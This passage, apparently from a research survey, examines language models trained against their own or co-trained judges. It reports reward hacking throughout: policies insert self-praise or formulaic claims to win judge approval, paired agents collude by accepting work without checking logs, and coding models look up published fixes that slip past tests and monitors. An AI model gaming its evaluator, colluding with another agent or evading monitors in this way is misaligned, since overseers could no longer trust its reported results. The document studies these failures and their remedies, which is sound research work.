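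The last result matters because those judgements had no labels, so the two models could have adapted to each other without getting better, but this did not happen on this task. But the frozen verifier's feedback was inaccurate from the start, so the comparison mainly shows that a trained verifier is more useful than a poor one. A fairer test would first train a verifier on as many labelled solutions as the joint version uses, and then freeze it.

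On harder mathematics, the evidence about individual steps comes from ProcessBench, which contains solutions with known errors. Its score, out of 100, combines a verifier's accuracy on correct and on faulty solutions. RL Tango's verifier averaged 43.9, slightly ahead of Skywork-PRM-7B, the best reward model of similar size in the comparison, at 42.1. It scored much higher on the two harder sets of problems (37.8 against 22.9 and 36.3 against 21.0) but lower on the two easier sets. The verifier had learned something general about mathematical errors, though it still missed many. Like VerifyBench, ProcessBench is a fixed benchmark, so its scores don't measure whether the verifier recognised errors in its own policy's latest solutions.

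### Comparing the three schedules

Wolf and colleagues tested retraining the verifier in rounds, and Han and colleagues compared a frozen critic with one that learned at every iteration. Neither team compared frozen, periodically retrained and jointly trained verifiers under the same conditions. That comparison would help show how often a verifier needs to be updated.

A fair experiment would give each version the same starting policy, starting verifier and number of labels. With 10,000 labels and 1,000 training steps, the frozen verifier could learn from all 10,000 labels before policy training begins. The periodically retrained verifier could learn from 2,000 at each of five points, and the jointly trained one from ten at every step. A fourth verifier could also update at every step, but only on labelled outputs from the original policy. If it did as well as the jointly trained one, the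 benefit of joint training would come from updating the verifier often, not from showing it the policy's latest behaviour.

At regular intervals, researchers would label a separate sample of each policy's latest outputs and keep those labels out of training. They could then detect co-adaptation by tracking the policy's true success rate and the verifier's false-positive rate. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator may co-adapt into a new, hidden form of reward hacking. Researchers would need several training runs of each version to detect differences as small as Cooper's half a point.

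After training, researchers could freeze each verifier and train a new policy against it, as Anil, Kirchner and their colleagues did. A verifier that has learned to reject only the exploits of the policy it was trained with would probably fail this test.

The separate labels should also come from a different source than the training labels. In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, the same large reward model supplied the preferences and measured the results, so any answer it overrated would have counted as a real improvement.

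## Language-model experiments in which the judge has no outside labels

Cooper's reward model gets fresh labels from a rule-based program at every step. Many tasks have no such program and no reference answers, and hiring people to judge the outputs is expensive. Some developers therefore reward a model for answers that the model itself approves of or gives most often. The policy and the verifier are then the same network, or two copies of it, and there are no outside labels to correct either one.

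### Majority voting

The simplest reward of this kind is a vote. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that training on this reward makes the most common answer more likely until the model gives no other. If that answer is wrong, the model ends up giving it every time and still earns the full reward.

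Zhang and colleagues' proof treats each question separately and assumes that the most probable answer always wins the vote. Only that answer earns a reward, so every update raises its probability p. They conclude that p must approach 1 because it keeps rising and can't exceed 1. This argument is incomplete, since p could keep rising but level off below 1. The conclusion still holds for small updates, because p then grows at a rate of at least p²(1 − p)², which stays positive until p reaches 1.

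Suppose a model chooses among three answers, and only B is correct. A softmax function turns the answers' scores into probabilities. An update changes each score by the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. With a learning rate of 1, the probabilities change as follows.

| Updates | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
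| 1 | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 5 | 79% | 11% | 10% |
| 10 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The average reward equals A's probability, so the recorded reward rises from 0.40 to 0.91 while accuracy falls from 35% to 5%. If A had been correct, the same ten updates would have raised accuracy to 91%.

Training on majority votes can work well at first because the most common answer is often right. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 78.2% on MATH500, the same as one trained on reference answers with GRPO. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards that come from the model itself, including some that increase with its confidence. With all of them, accuracy rose and then fell, and the timing of the fall depended more on the model's initial tendencies than on the training settings.

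Sharing weights across questions can worsen the problem, because a model that answers "0" to every problem is always consistent with itself. But He and colleagues also found that training on a small dataset avoided collapse, even when the model initially preferred the wrong answer to every question in it.

### Keeping other answers alive

Developers often try to prevent collapse by encouraging *exploration*, which here means anything in the training that keeps the model spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how much is enough. In their simplest case, an answer's reward is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and a pull of strength c draws the model toward giving all n answers equally often. The outcome changes at two values of c:

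1/n and n / (4(n − 1))

For three answers, the two thresholds for c are 1/3 and 3/8. Below 1/3, the model almost always commits to whichever answer led at the start, though not completely. At c = 0.3, for example, the leading answer's probability settles at 72%. Above 3/8, the model ends up giving each answer a third of the time. Between the thresholds, the result depends on the starting probabilities. If they are 40%, 30% and 30%, the model commits to the leading answer when c is below 0.36 and spreads out evenly when c is above it.

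Neither outcome helps if the leading answer is wrong. The pull treats all answers alike, so it can keep B available but can't move it ahead of A.

Hwang and Hwang then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model by majority vote on 128 MATH500 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem. A solution received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the majority, and every solution also received a bonus of c × log(8/k), where k is the number of solutions with the same answer. If seven solutions agree and one differs, each of the seven receives 1 + c × log(8/7) and the other receives c × log 8. The differing solution therefore receives more when c exceeds 1/log 7, or 0.514.

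The experiment matched this prediction. After 200 steps without a bonus, the model had collapsed onto one answer for 66% to 79% of the problems counted. With the bonus at c = 0.6, the share was at most 2%. But when Hwang and Hwang added the same bonus after GRPO had divided by the standard deviation, the share was 62% to 77%. Near collapse, that division roughly triples the weight of the vote but doesn't change a bonus added afterward.

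The bonus prevented collapse but removed most of the gain in single-solution accuracy, which was 35.4% before training, 48.1% after training without the bonus, and 36.5% after training with it. The bonus raised the share of problems for which at least one of 32 sampled solutions was correct from 56.1% to 71.0%. When a separate reward model picked the best of 32 solutions, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The untrained model reached 60.3% under the same selection, so training lowered accuracy in both cases when a good selector was available.

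### A hidden audit of self-play

Voting works only when answers are easy to compare. A language model acting as a judge can score any text, and developers can use the policy itself as that judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems. Training ran for two rounds, each with three stages:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
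2. The same model, with instructions to act as a strict grader, scores each answer without seeing a reference answer.
3. Training pairs an answer that the model accepted with one that it rejected for the same question, and makes the accepted one more likely.

Meanwhile, a program compared the model's final answers with the reference answers on 1,319 test problems. Neither the judge nor the training used the results of this audit.

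In the main experiment, the model had to return a final answer and a short trace. Zhou switched off its reasoning mode to keep accuracy low and leave many wrong answers for training to act on. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while accuracy went from 0.21 to 0.20. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter and stayed tidy, but their arithmetic was still wrong.

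The gap between the pass rate and accuracy depends on the judge's two kinds of error:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

Before training, accuracy was 0.209. The judge's false-positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepts, was 0.651, and its false-negative rate (FNR), the share of correct answers it rejects, was about 0.036. These figures give a gap of 0.51. The judge accepted far too many answers from the start, and self-play widened the gap to 0.74.

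The gap therefore can't exceed 1 − accuracy, which is 0.80 here. No experiment could violate this bound, because a pass rate can't exceed 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The bound is useful for showing where the damage can be large. When Zhou let the model reason normally, accuracy before training was 0.84 and the gap after training was only about 0.09. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, so the gap was small mainly because there were few wrong answers to accept.

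Low accuracy also occurs without suppression. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that reasoned normally solved 30% of recent programming problems, and its own verdicts overstated its accuracy by 28 percentage points before any self-play.

A control run suggests that the judge's reward caused the inflation. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the reference answers and kept the rest of the method the same, the gap moved by less than 0.01 and accuracy rose by 0.03. However, with a Gemma model as both policy and judge, the inflation appeared in only three of five runs.

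### Policy drift and judge drift

Zhou trained the same model that did the judging, so a higher pass rate could mean that the policy's errors had become more convincing, that the judge had become more lenient, or both. To isolate the first effect, Zhou froze the original judge and had it score answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate still rose, from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8-billion-parameter model, while the number of wrong answers barely changed. A change in the policy alone can therefore inflate the pass rate. Zhou doesn't report the reverse test, in which the trained judge would score the original answers, so the experiment doesn't show how far the judge itself drifted.

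Judges that were not used in training also accepted wrong answers more often. The table shows the share of the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before self-play | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma, 12 billion | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% | 77% |
| Llama, Gemma and the original Qwen3 all accept | 44% | 55% |

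These figures come from one run. Across three runs, the share that all three model families accepted rose to 65% on average. Requiring unanimous approval helps most when judges make different mistakes, and these judges tended to make the same ones. In the run shown, all three accepted 581 wrong answers, while independent errors would have produced about 497.

Using the three judges as the training reward made the problem worse without changing accuracy. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a larger Qwen3 judge that had no role in the reward rose from 56% to 85%.

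### Judges that commit to an answer first

Zhou also told the judge to solve each problem itself and to reject an answer if it was unsure, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the policy's answer only if they matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the policy's answer throughout. When the policy's answer was hidden, the result was almost the same, and the judge accepted 97% of correct answers.

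(This is a narrower kind of commitment than in a prover-verifier game, where the verifier commits to a strategy for every problem.)

A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was 7% here. The observed rate was 71.9%, which shows that the answer the judge was shown influenced its verdict, even when it was told to work independently.

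The test conditions favoured this remedy because the judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%. The judge's own answers therefore served as a mostly correct answer key. A judge no better than the policy would share many of its mistakes and approve them, much as a majority vote does. When Zhou used judges to pick the best of 16 programs, committing first cut the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge but raised it from 0.59 to 0.64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter one. Extra computation may also explain some of the benefit, since in the Gemma experiments the judge that solved problems first could write up to 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments) and the ordinary judge only 256.

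When used as the training reward, the stricter judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. It prevented inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat. It also requires a final answer that can be matched exactly, which rules out essays and most advice.

### A small share of true answers

Training a model on its own judgement can greatly raise accuracy before it fails. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K. After each solution, an evaluator was given the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". With the model as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did with reference answers.

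This model could write out its reasoning, so it could earn approval by getting more answers right. Zhou's model had little room to improve this way, which may be why the two results look so different.

Rentschler and Roberts compared a live evaluator, which changed with the policy, with a frozen copy of the starting model. Accuracy was similar with both. Like Zhou's result with a frozen judge, this suggests that changes in the judge's weights matter less than changes in the policy. But the comparison covered only the early, successful part of training.

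After much longer training with the live evaluator, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer or including the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the scores of four evaluators, three of them frozen models from other families, made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

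Rentschler and Roberts did prevent this by showing the evaluator the correct answer to a small, fixed share of the training problems before asking for its verdict. Accuracy stayed stable when the share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

An empty phrase would still work on the other 99% of problems, so it is surprising that 1% is enough. The reason may be that the reward is the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", although Rentschler and Roberts didn't test this. Suppose a persuasive phrase raises that probability from 0.90 to 0.99 on ordinary problems, which increases the reward by about 0.095. When the evaluator can identify the answer as wrong, the probability might be 0.0001, which gives a reward of −9.2. One such loss in every hundred problems cancels nearly all of the gain from the other 99. The training method doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation, so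 large losses keep their size. If the reward were 0 or 1, the 1% might have much less effect.

### Filtering the questions

Some systems also have the model write its own questions. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, used such a system to study two safeguards separately: a filter on the questions that enter training and a reward based on true answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes short Python programs and then, with a different prompt, predicts what they print. The filter runs each program twice and admits it only if it works and prints the same output both times.

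The reward for a prediction depends either on whether it matches the real output or on the share of 16 predictions that agree with it. The question writer gets a higher reward when predictions fail, judged against either the real output or the output it claimed for its program. Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simple artificial language whose programs always return a single integer. The table gives accuracy after training; before training, it was about 14% for Python and 53% for the simple language.

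| Question writer's reward | Prediction reward | Filter | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real output | Real output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

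With the filter on, rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding the truth. Without it, every Python run collapsed, including those that rewarded real outputs. The model had begun to write programs whose output varied between executions, so even the real output was partly arbitrary. Programs in the simple language can't vary in this way, and the runs there that rewarded real outputs stayed near their starting accuracy. Pu and colleagues' conclusion that no reward is enough without a filter therefore holds for Python but not for the simple language.

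The filter also supplies outside information, because whether a program passes depends on the Python interpreter. The filter gives no feedback on whether the model's predictions are right, but it ensures that each question has one definite answer. A comparable filter would be harder to build for tasks without an interpreter.

Small leaks in the filter did damage that ordinary tests missed. Pu and colleagues let through a fixed share of the programs that failed the filter, with both rewards based on the model's own outputs. At a 5% leak, the difference between agreement and true accuracy during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. Test accuracy was still 65.1% at a 20% leak, then fell to 0.4% at 40%. An average over a broader set of tests did not show this collapse, staying slightly above its starting value even at 40%.

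### Acceptance that loosens without training

A judge can also become more lenient during a long interaction, even though its weights don't change. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied two Qwen3.6-27B agents that check each other's work over ten episodes, a set-up taken from an earlier study by Shi, Zhang and Yang. In each episode, both agents complete a task, exchange short messages and give a verdict on the other's work. The rule is that an agent should accept the work only after receiving the other agent's complete work log. The logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, but the messages can carry only about 1,000, so the agents should always reject.

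After each episode, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the truth, and each writes a private note that it can read later. This outside feedback is accurate, but it measures whether the work was correct, while the rule concerns whether anyone checked it. Because the agents complete 87% of their tasks correctly, accepting work without the log earns 8.7 points out of 10 on average, and following the rule earns 1.3.

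No agent accepted without the log in the first episode, but every agent had done so at least once by the sixth. Across the ten episodes, both agents accepted without the log 65.0% of the time. Such an acceptance provides no information about whether a particular piece of work is correct, beyond the 87% chance that any piece is.

The notes seem to cause the change. After an agent had followed the rule and been told it was wrong, it accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time if it had written a note relaxing the rule, and 9% of the time if it had not. Shi, Zhang and Yang had found at least one episode of mutual unchecked acceptance in 93.6% of interactions across ten models.

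Agents that have learned to accept unchecked work can keep doing so after the original cause is gone. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested agents after telling them that rewards had stopped, or that a new partner with no memory of earlier episodes had replaced the old one. According to Luo and colleagues' summary, the agents still accepted unchecked work.

A natural remedy is to penalise agents for accepting bad work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. If the other agent is right with probability p, rejecting without the log pays better only when

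λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

The penalty λ has to be larger when the agents are better at their tasks. At p = 0.87, λ must exceed about 11, and at p = 0.99 it must exceed 196.

Luo and colleagues instead trained the model with rewards that depended on the evidence. Without the log, rejecting earned 0 and accepting lost 1, whether or not the work was correct. With the log, a right verdict earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1. A program checked whether the log had arrived. They also rewarded each agent for completing its own task, because a version without that reward became worse at the tasks. The agents still saw the original, misleading feedback during training and testing.

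After 192 training interactions of six episodes each, mutual unchecked acceptance on ten new task sequences fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0% (one episode out of 100). Task success was 87.0% before training and 86.5% after. A trained agent paired with an untrained partner accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, so the improvement doesn't depend on both agents being trained.

When the messages were long enough to carry the log, acceptances without the complete log fell only from 47.5% to 33.0% of verdicts, although the program's strict check missed some logs in a slightly different format. Luo and colleagues trained and tested in the same environment, with the same kinds of task. Other uses would need their own check on the evidence, and an agent that can edit its own records could fake that evidence. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues suggest cryptographically signed tool outputs,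 or logs that agents can add to but not change.

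## What developers report from full-scale training

Most of the language-model experiments described so far used policies of 8 billion parameters or fewer and one type of task. Companies that train much larger models have published accounts of updating judges along with the policy or between rounds of training. These accounts cover widely used systems, but they describe engineering decisions more often than experiments.

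### A second check on the verifier's criticisms

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model at the Chinese company DeepSeek to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Cooper and RL Tango could compare final answers with a reference, but many proofs have no final answer to compare. A learned verifier therefore reads each proof, lists its faults and gives it a score: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned a reward of

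1 − |its score − the mathematician's score|

This reward leaves a loophole, because the verifier can give a bad proof the correct low score while inventing the faults. To close it, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade the verifier's criticisms too, and trained a *meta-verifier* on those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the faults exist and justify the score. They multiply the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score backed by invented faults can receive no reward.

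The criticisms' average grade rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the same meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the grades, so the grades could have risen just as much if the verifier had only learned to write criticisms that the meta-verifier overrated.

The policy writes a proof and then assesses it. Shao and colleagues added the assessment because the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward. The other 24% depends on whether the policy's own score matches the verifier's and whether its analysis passes meta-verification. A policy that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it accurately lists the faults and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect.

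This scheme rewards honesty only about flaws that the verifier detects. Suppose the verifier gives full marks to a proof with a fatal flaw. A policy that calls the proof correct can get a reward of 1, but one that points out the flaw gets at most 0.76, because the score it gives the proof doesn't match the verifier's.

Each round of training began with the verifier. The policy then started from the verifier's weights and trained against its scores. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined the skills of both. This is closer to periodic retraining than to joint training, but the shared weights make the policy and the verifier more likely to have the same blind spots.

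A stronger policy writes proofs with subtler errors, so the verifier needs new labels. Mathematicians supplied them at first, with the verifier's analyses to help them. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. For every analysis that reports a fault, several rounds of meta-verification vote on whether the fault is real.
3. If enough of the lowest-scoring analyses survive the vote, the proof gets that lowest score. If no reported fault survives, the proof counts as correct. Any other proof goes to an expert or out of the data.

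Repeating the analysis helps catch faults that the verifier detects only occasionally, but not a kind of error it can't detect at all. In that case, the procedure labels the faulty proof as correct, and the next verifier trains on that label. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgements, but they don't say how often.

The best evidence that the verifier stayed useful comes from mathematicians who graded the final model's proofs for three contests. The model fully solved 20 of 24 problems, including five of six from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human entrant. For each problem, the model kept a pool of candidate proofs, checked each one 64 times and refined the best, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. This search favours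 proofs that pass the checks, so a common exploit should have produced wrong proofs that passed all 64. The proofs for the fully solved problems did pass all 64, and for the other problems the model typically identified real faults in its own proofs.

That is good evidence that acceptance was still informative after several rounds. It doesn't give a precise false-positive rate, because only four of the final proofs were faulty or incomplete. A checker that accepted half of all faulty proofs would still reject all four one time in sixteen.

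The model also outscored GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but this comparison is weaker because DeepSeek's own verifier did the scoring, and only DeepSeek's model had been trained to satisfy a related verifier.

### A critic that learns from other tasks

When the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, in 2025, it used the model as its own critic. For tasks such as creative writing, the model wrote several responses, compared them in pairs against written criteria, and ranked them. Moonshot trained the critic on human and other preference data before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the critic on the policy's latest attempts at tasks whose outcomes could be checked against reference answers or by running tests.

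Like Cooper, this method gives the critic fresh outside labels for the policy's current behaviour, but the labels cover mathematics and code, while the critic's rewards cover essays and conversation. Moonshot expects better judgement on the first group to carry over to the second, and for some exploits it might. If the policy claims success in programs that fail their tests, the critic can learn to score such claims lower on other tasks too. But the labels don't cover a trick that works only in essays. Moonshot reports neither the critic's accuracy on subjective tasks nor a comparison with a frozen critic, so the transfer is plausible but unproven.

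Written rules fill part of the gap. Two of them, which Moonshot introduced to prevent reward hacking, forbid the model to open with a compliment or to explain why its response is good. Rules this specific suggest that Moonshot had seen both habits, or expected them. Moonshot acknowledges that the rules also discourage disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and that the critic may therefore prefer confident answers where doubt would be appropriate. Labels from mathematics and code may not correct this, because tests of the final result don't measure how confident the answer sounds.

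In July 2025, more than 3,000 blind user votes placed Kimi K2 fifth on a public leaderboard, ahead of every other open model. These votes came from outside the company and make a general collapse in quality unlikely. They don't show how much the critic contributed, and people can be swayed by confident answers too.

DeepSeek later used the policy as a judge in training its 2026 model, V4. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, each against reward models suited to its area, and then training a single model to imitate them all. The blog post *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) reports that the policy itself acts as the judge on tasks that are hard to verify, and that training improves its answers and its judgements together. Because the weights are shared, an update meant to improve the answers can also change the standard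 used to judge later ones.

### Outputs that praised themselves

The clearest account of a policy exploiting its judge comes from *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026). The team, which is part of Alibaba, trained models of up to 397 billion parameters to predict what a computer environment returns after an agent acts, such as the text a terminal displays after a command. A language-model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

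During training, the policy began inserting remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the score without making the predictions more accurate.

In response, the team removed the policy's reasoning so that the judge would see only the prediction. It also told the judge to require an exact match wherever the correct output is fully determined, so that praise earns nothing in those cases. For some of the data, the team kept a program that checks the prediction and returns only right or wrong. The team calls this program an objective anchor because no wording can influence it.

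The anchor has a small share of the reward. The judge's average, multiplied by 5, contributes up to 25 points, and the program gives 0 or 25. The team combines the judge's and program's scores in a ratio of 9 to 1. If that means a weighted average, praise that raises the judge's average by one point adds 4.5 to the reward, while failing the program's check subtracts only 2.5, so such praise would still increase the reward. In Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, correct answers on 1% of problems were nearly enough to prevent collapse, but their logarithmic reward allowed very large losses. Here the loss is capped, so the limits on what the judge saw and rewarded probably account for much of the remedies' effect. The team reports that its remedies were effective but gives no rate of self-praise before or after.

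The team repaired the judge by hand, changing its instructions and inputs, and does not describe training it on the policy's outputs. This was therefore reward hacking rather than co-adaptation, much like the cases with fixed verifiers.

### A monitor with a control run

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), from the same company, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a policy improves, so the verifier has to evolve with it. In one experiment, a coding model was trained to repair software and rewarded based on whether the finished program passed a set of tests. The tests didn't distinguish between repairs the model worked out and published ones it looked up. Before the team added a monitor, 4.3% of attempts retrieved material from existing solutions, and 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% of all attempts.

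The monitor reads the record of each attempt and penalises known shortcuts. After each stretch of training, another AI system examines recent attempts, particularly those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor, and adds any recurring new shortcut to the monitor's list. The table compares training with and without the monitor. An attempt counts as clean if it passed the tests and the monitor found no shortcut.

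| Benchmark | Passed, no monitor | Clean, no monitor | Passed, with monitor | Clean, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

The unmonitored model had a higher pass rate on all three benchmarks, but many of its passes depended on shortcuts. Late in training, its results excluding shortcuts fell sharply even when its pass rate stayed high.

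The size of the improvement is uncertain because the team used the monitor to judge what counted as clean. Training penalised only the shortcuts on the list, so a model that had switched to an unlisted shortcut would also look clean. The experiment also doesn't test the team's main claim, because it compares an updated monitor with no monitor, and a monitor with a fixed list might have done as well.

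*The Verification Horizon* also describes judges that were too lenient before any model was trained against them. When the team asked a model to evaluate whole programs written by other models, it sometimes fixed bugs before grading the code or explained away a failed test. The team checked its verdicts against the original projects' tests, which neither the evaluator nor the models being graded had written. Better instructions raised the share of cases in which the evaluator picked the best program from 57.9% to 67.4%, but even more detailed ones lowered it to 59.6%.

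### Missing comparisons and unreported failures

DeepSeek paid experts to grade criticisms, Moonshot tied its critic to executed tests, and Qwen kept a program in the reward. All three companies spent effort on labels that a policy can't sway with persuasive text, which suggests that their engineers didn't trust a learned judge by itself at full scale. None of the three accounts includes a run without those labels, so they don't show what would have happened without them. A second run of a very large model is expensive, and a company has little commercial reason to pay for one it expects to fail.

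Published reports are also a selective sample, because companies write them about models they release, and a run that collapsed and was abandoned may never appear. Even for released models, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds that production uses of written criteria are "often only partially documented". The self-praise in Qwen-AgentWorld is therefore good evidence that this failure occurs in large models, but the lack of similar accounts in other reports isn't evidence that it is rare.

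Outside investigators can sometimes see more. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research found that OpenAI agents had sought information about how an evaluation was scored (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). This shows that the agents put pressure on a verifier, but it doesn't show that the agents and the verifier adapted to each other. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the findings.

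A useful outside review of a judge trained alongside its policy could be fairly small. Independent experts could grade a random sample of 300 outputs that the final judge accepted. If they found no errors, then very probably less than about 1% of the outputs the judge accepts on similar tasks would be wrong.
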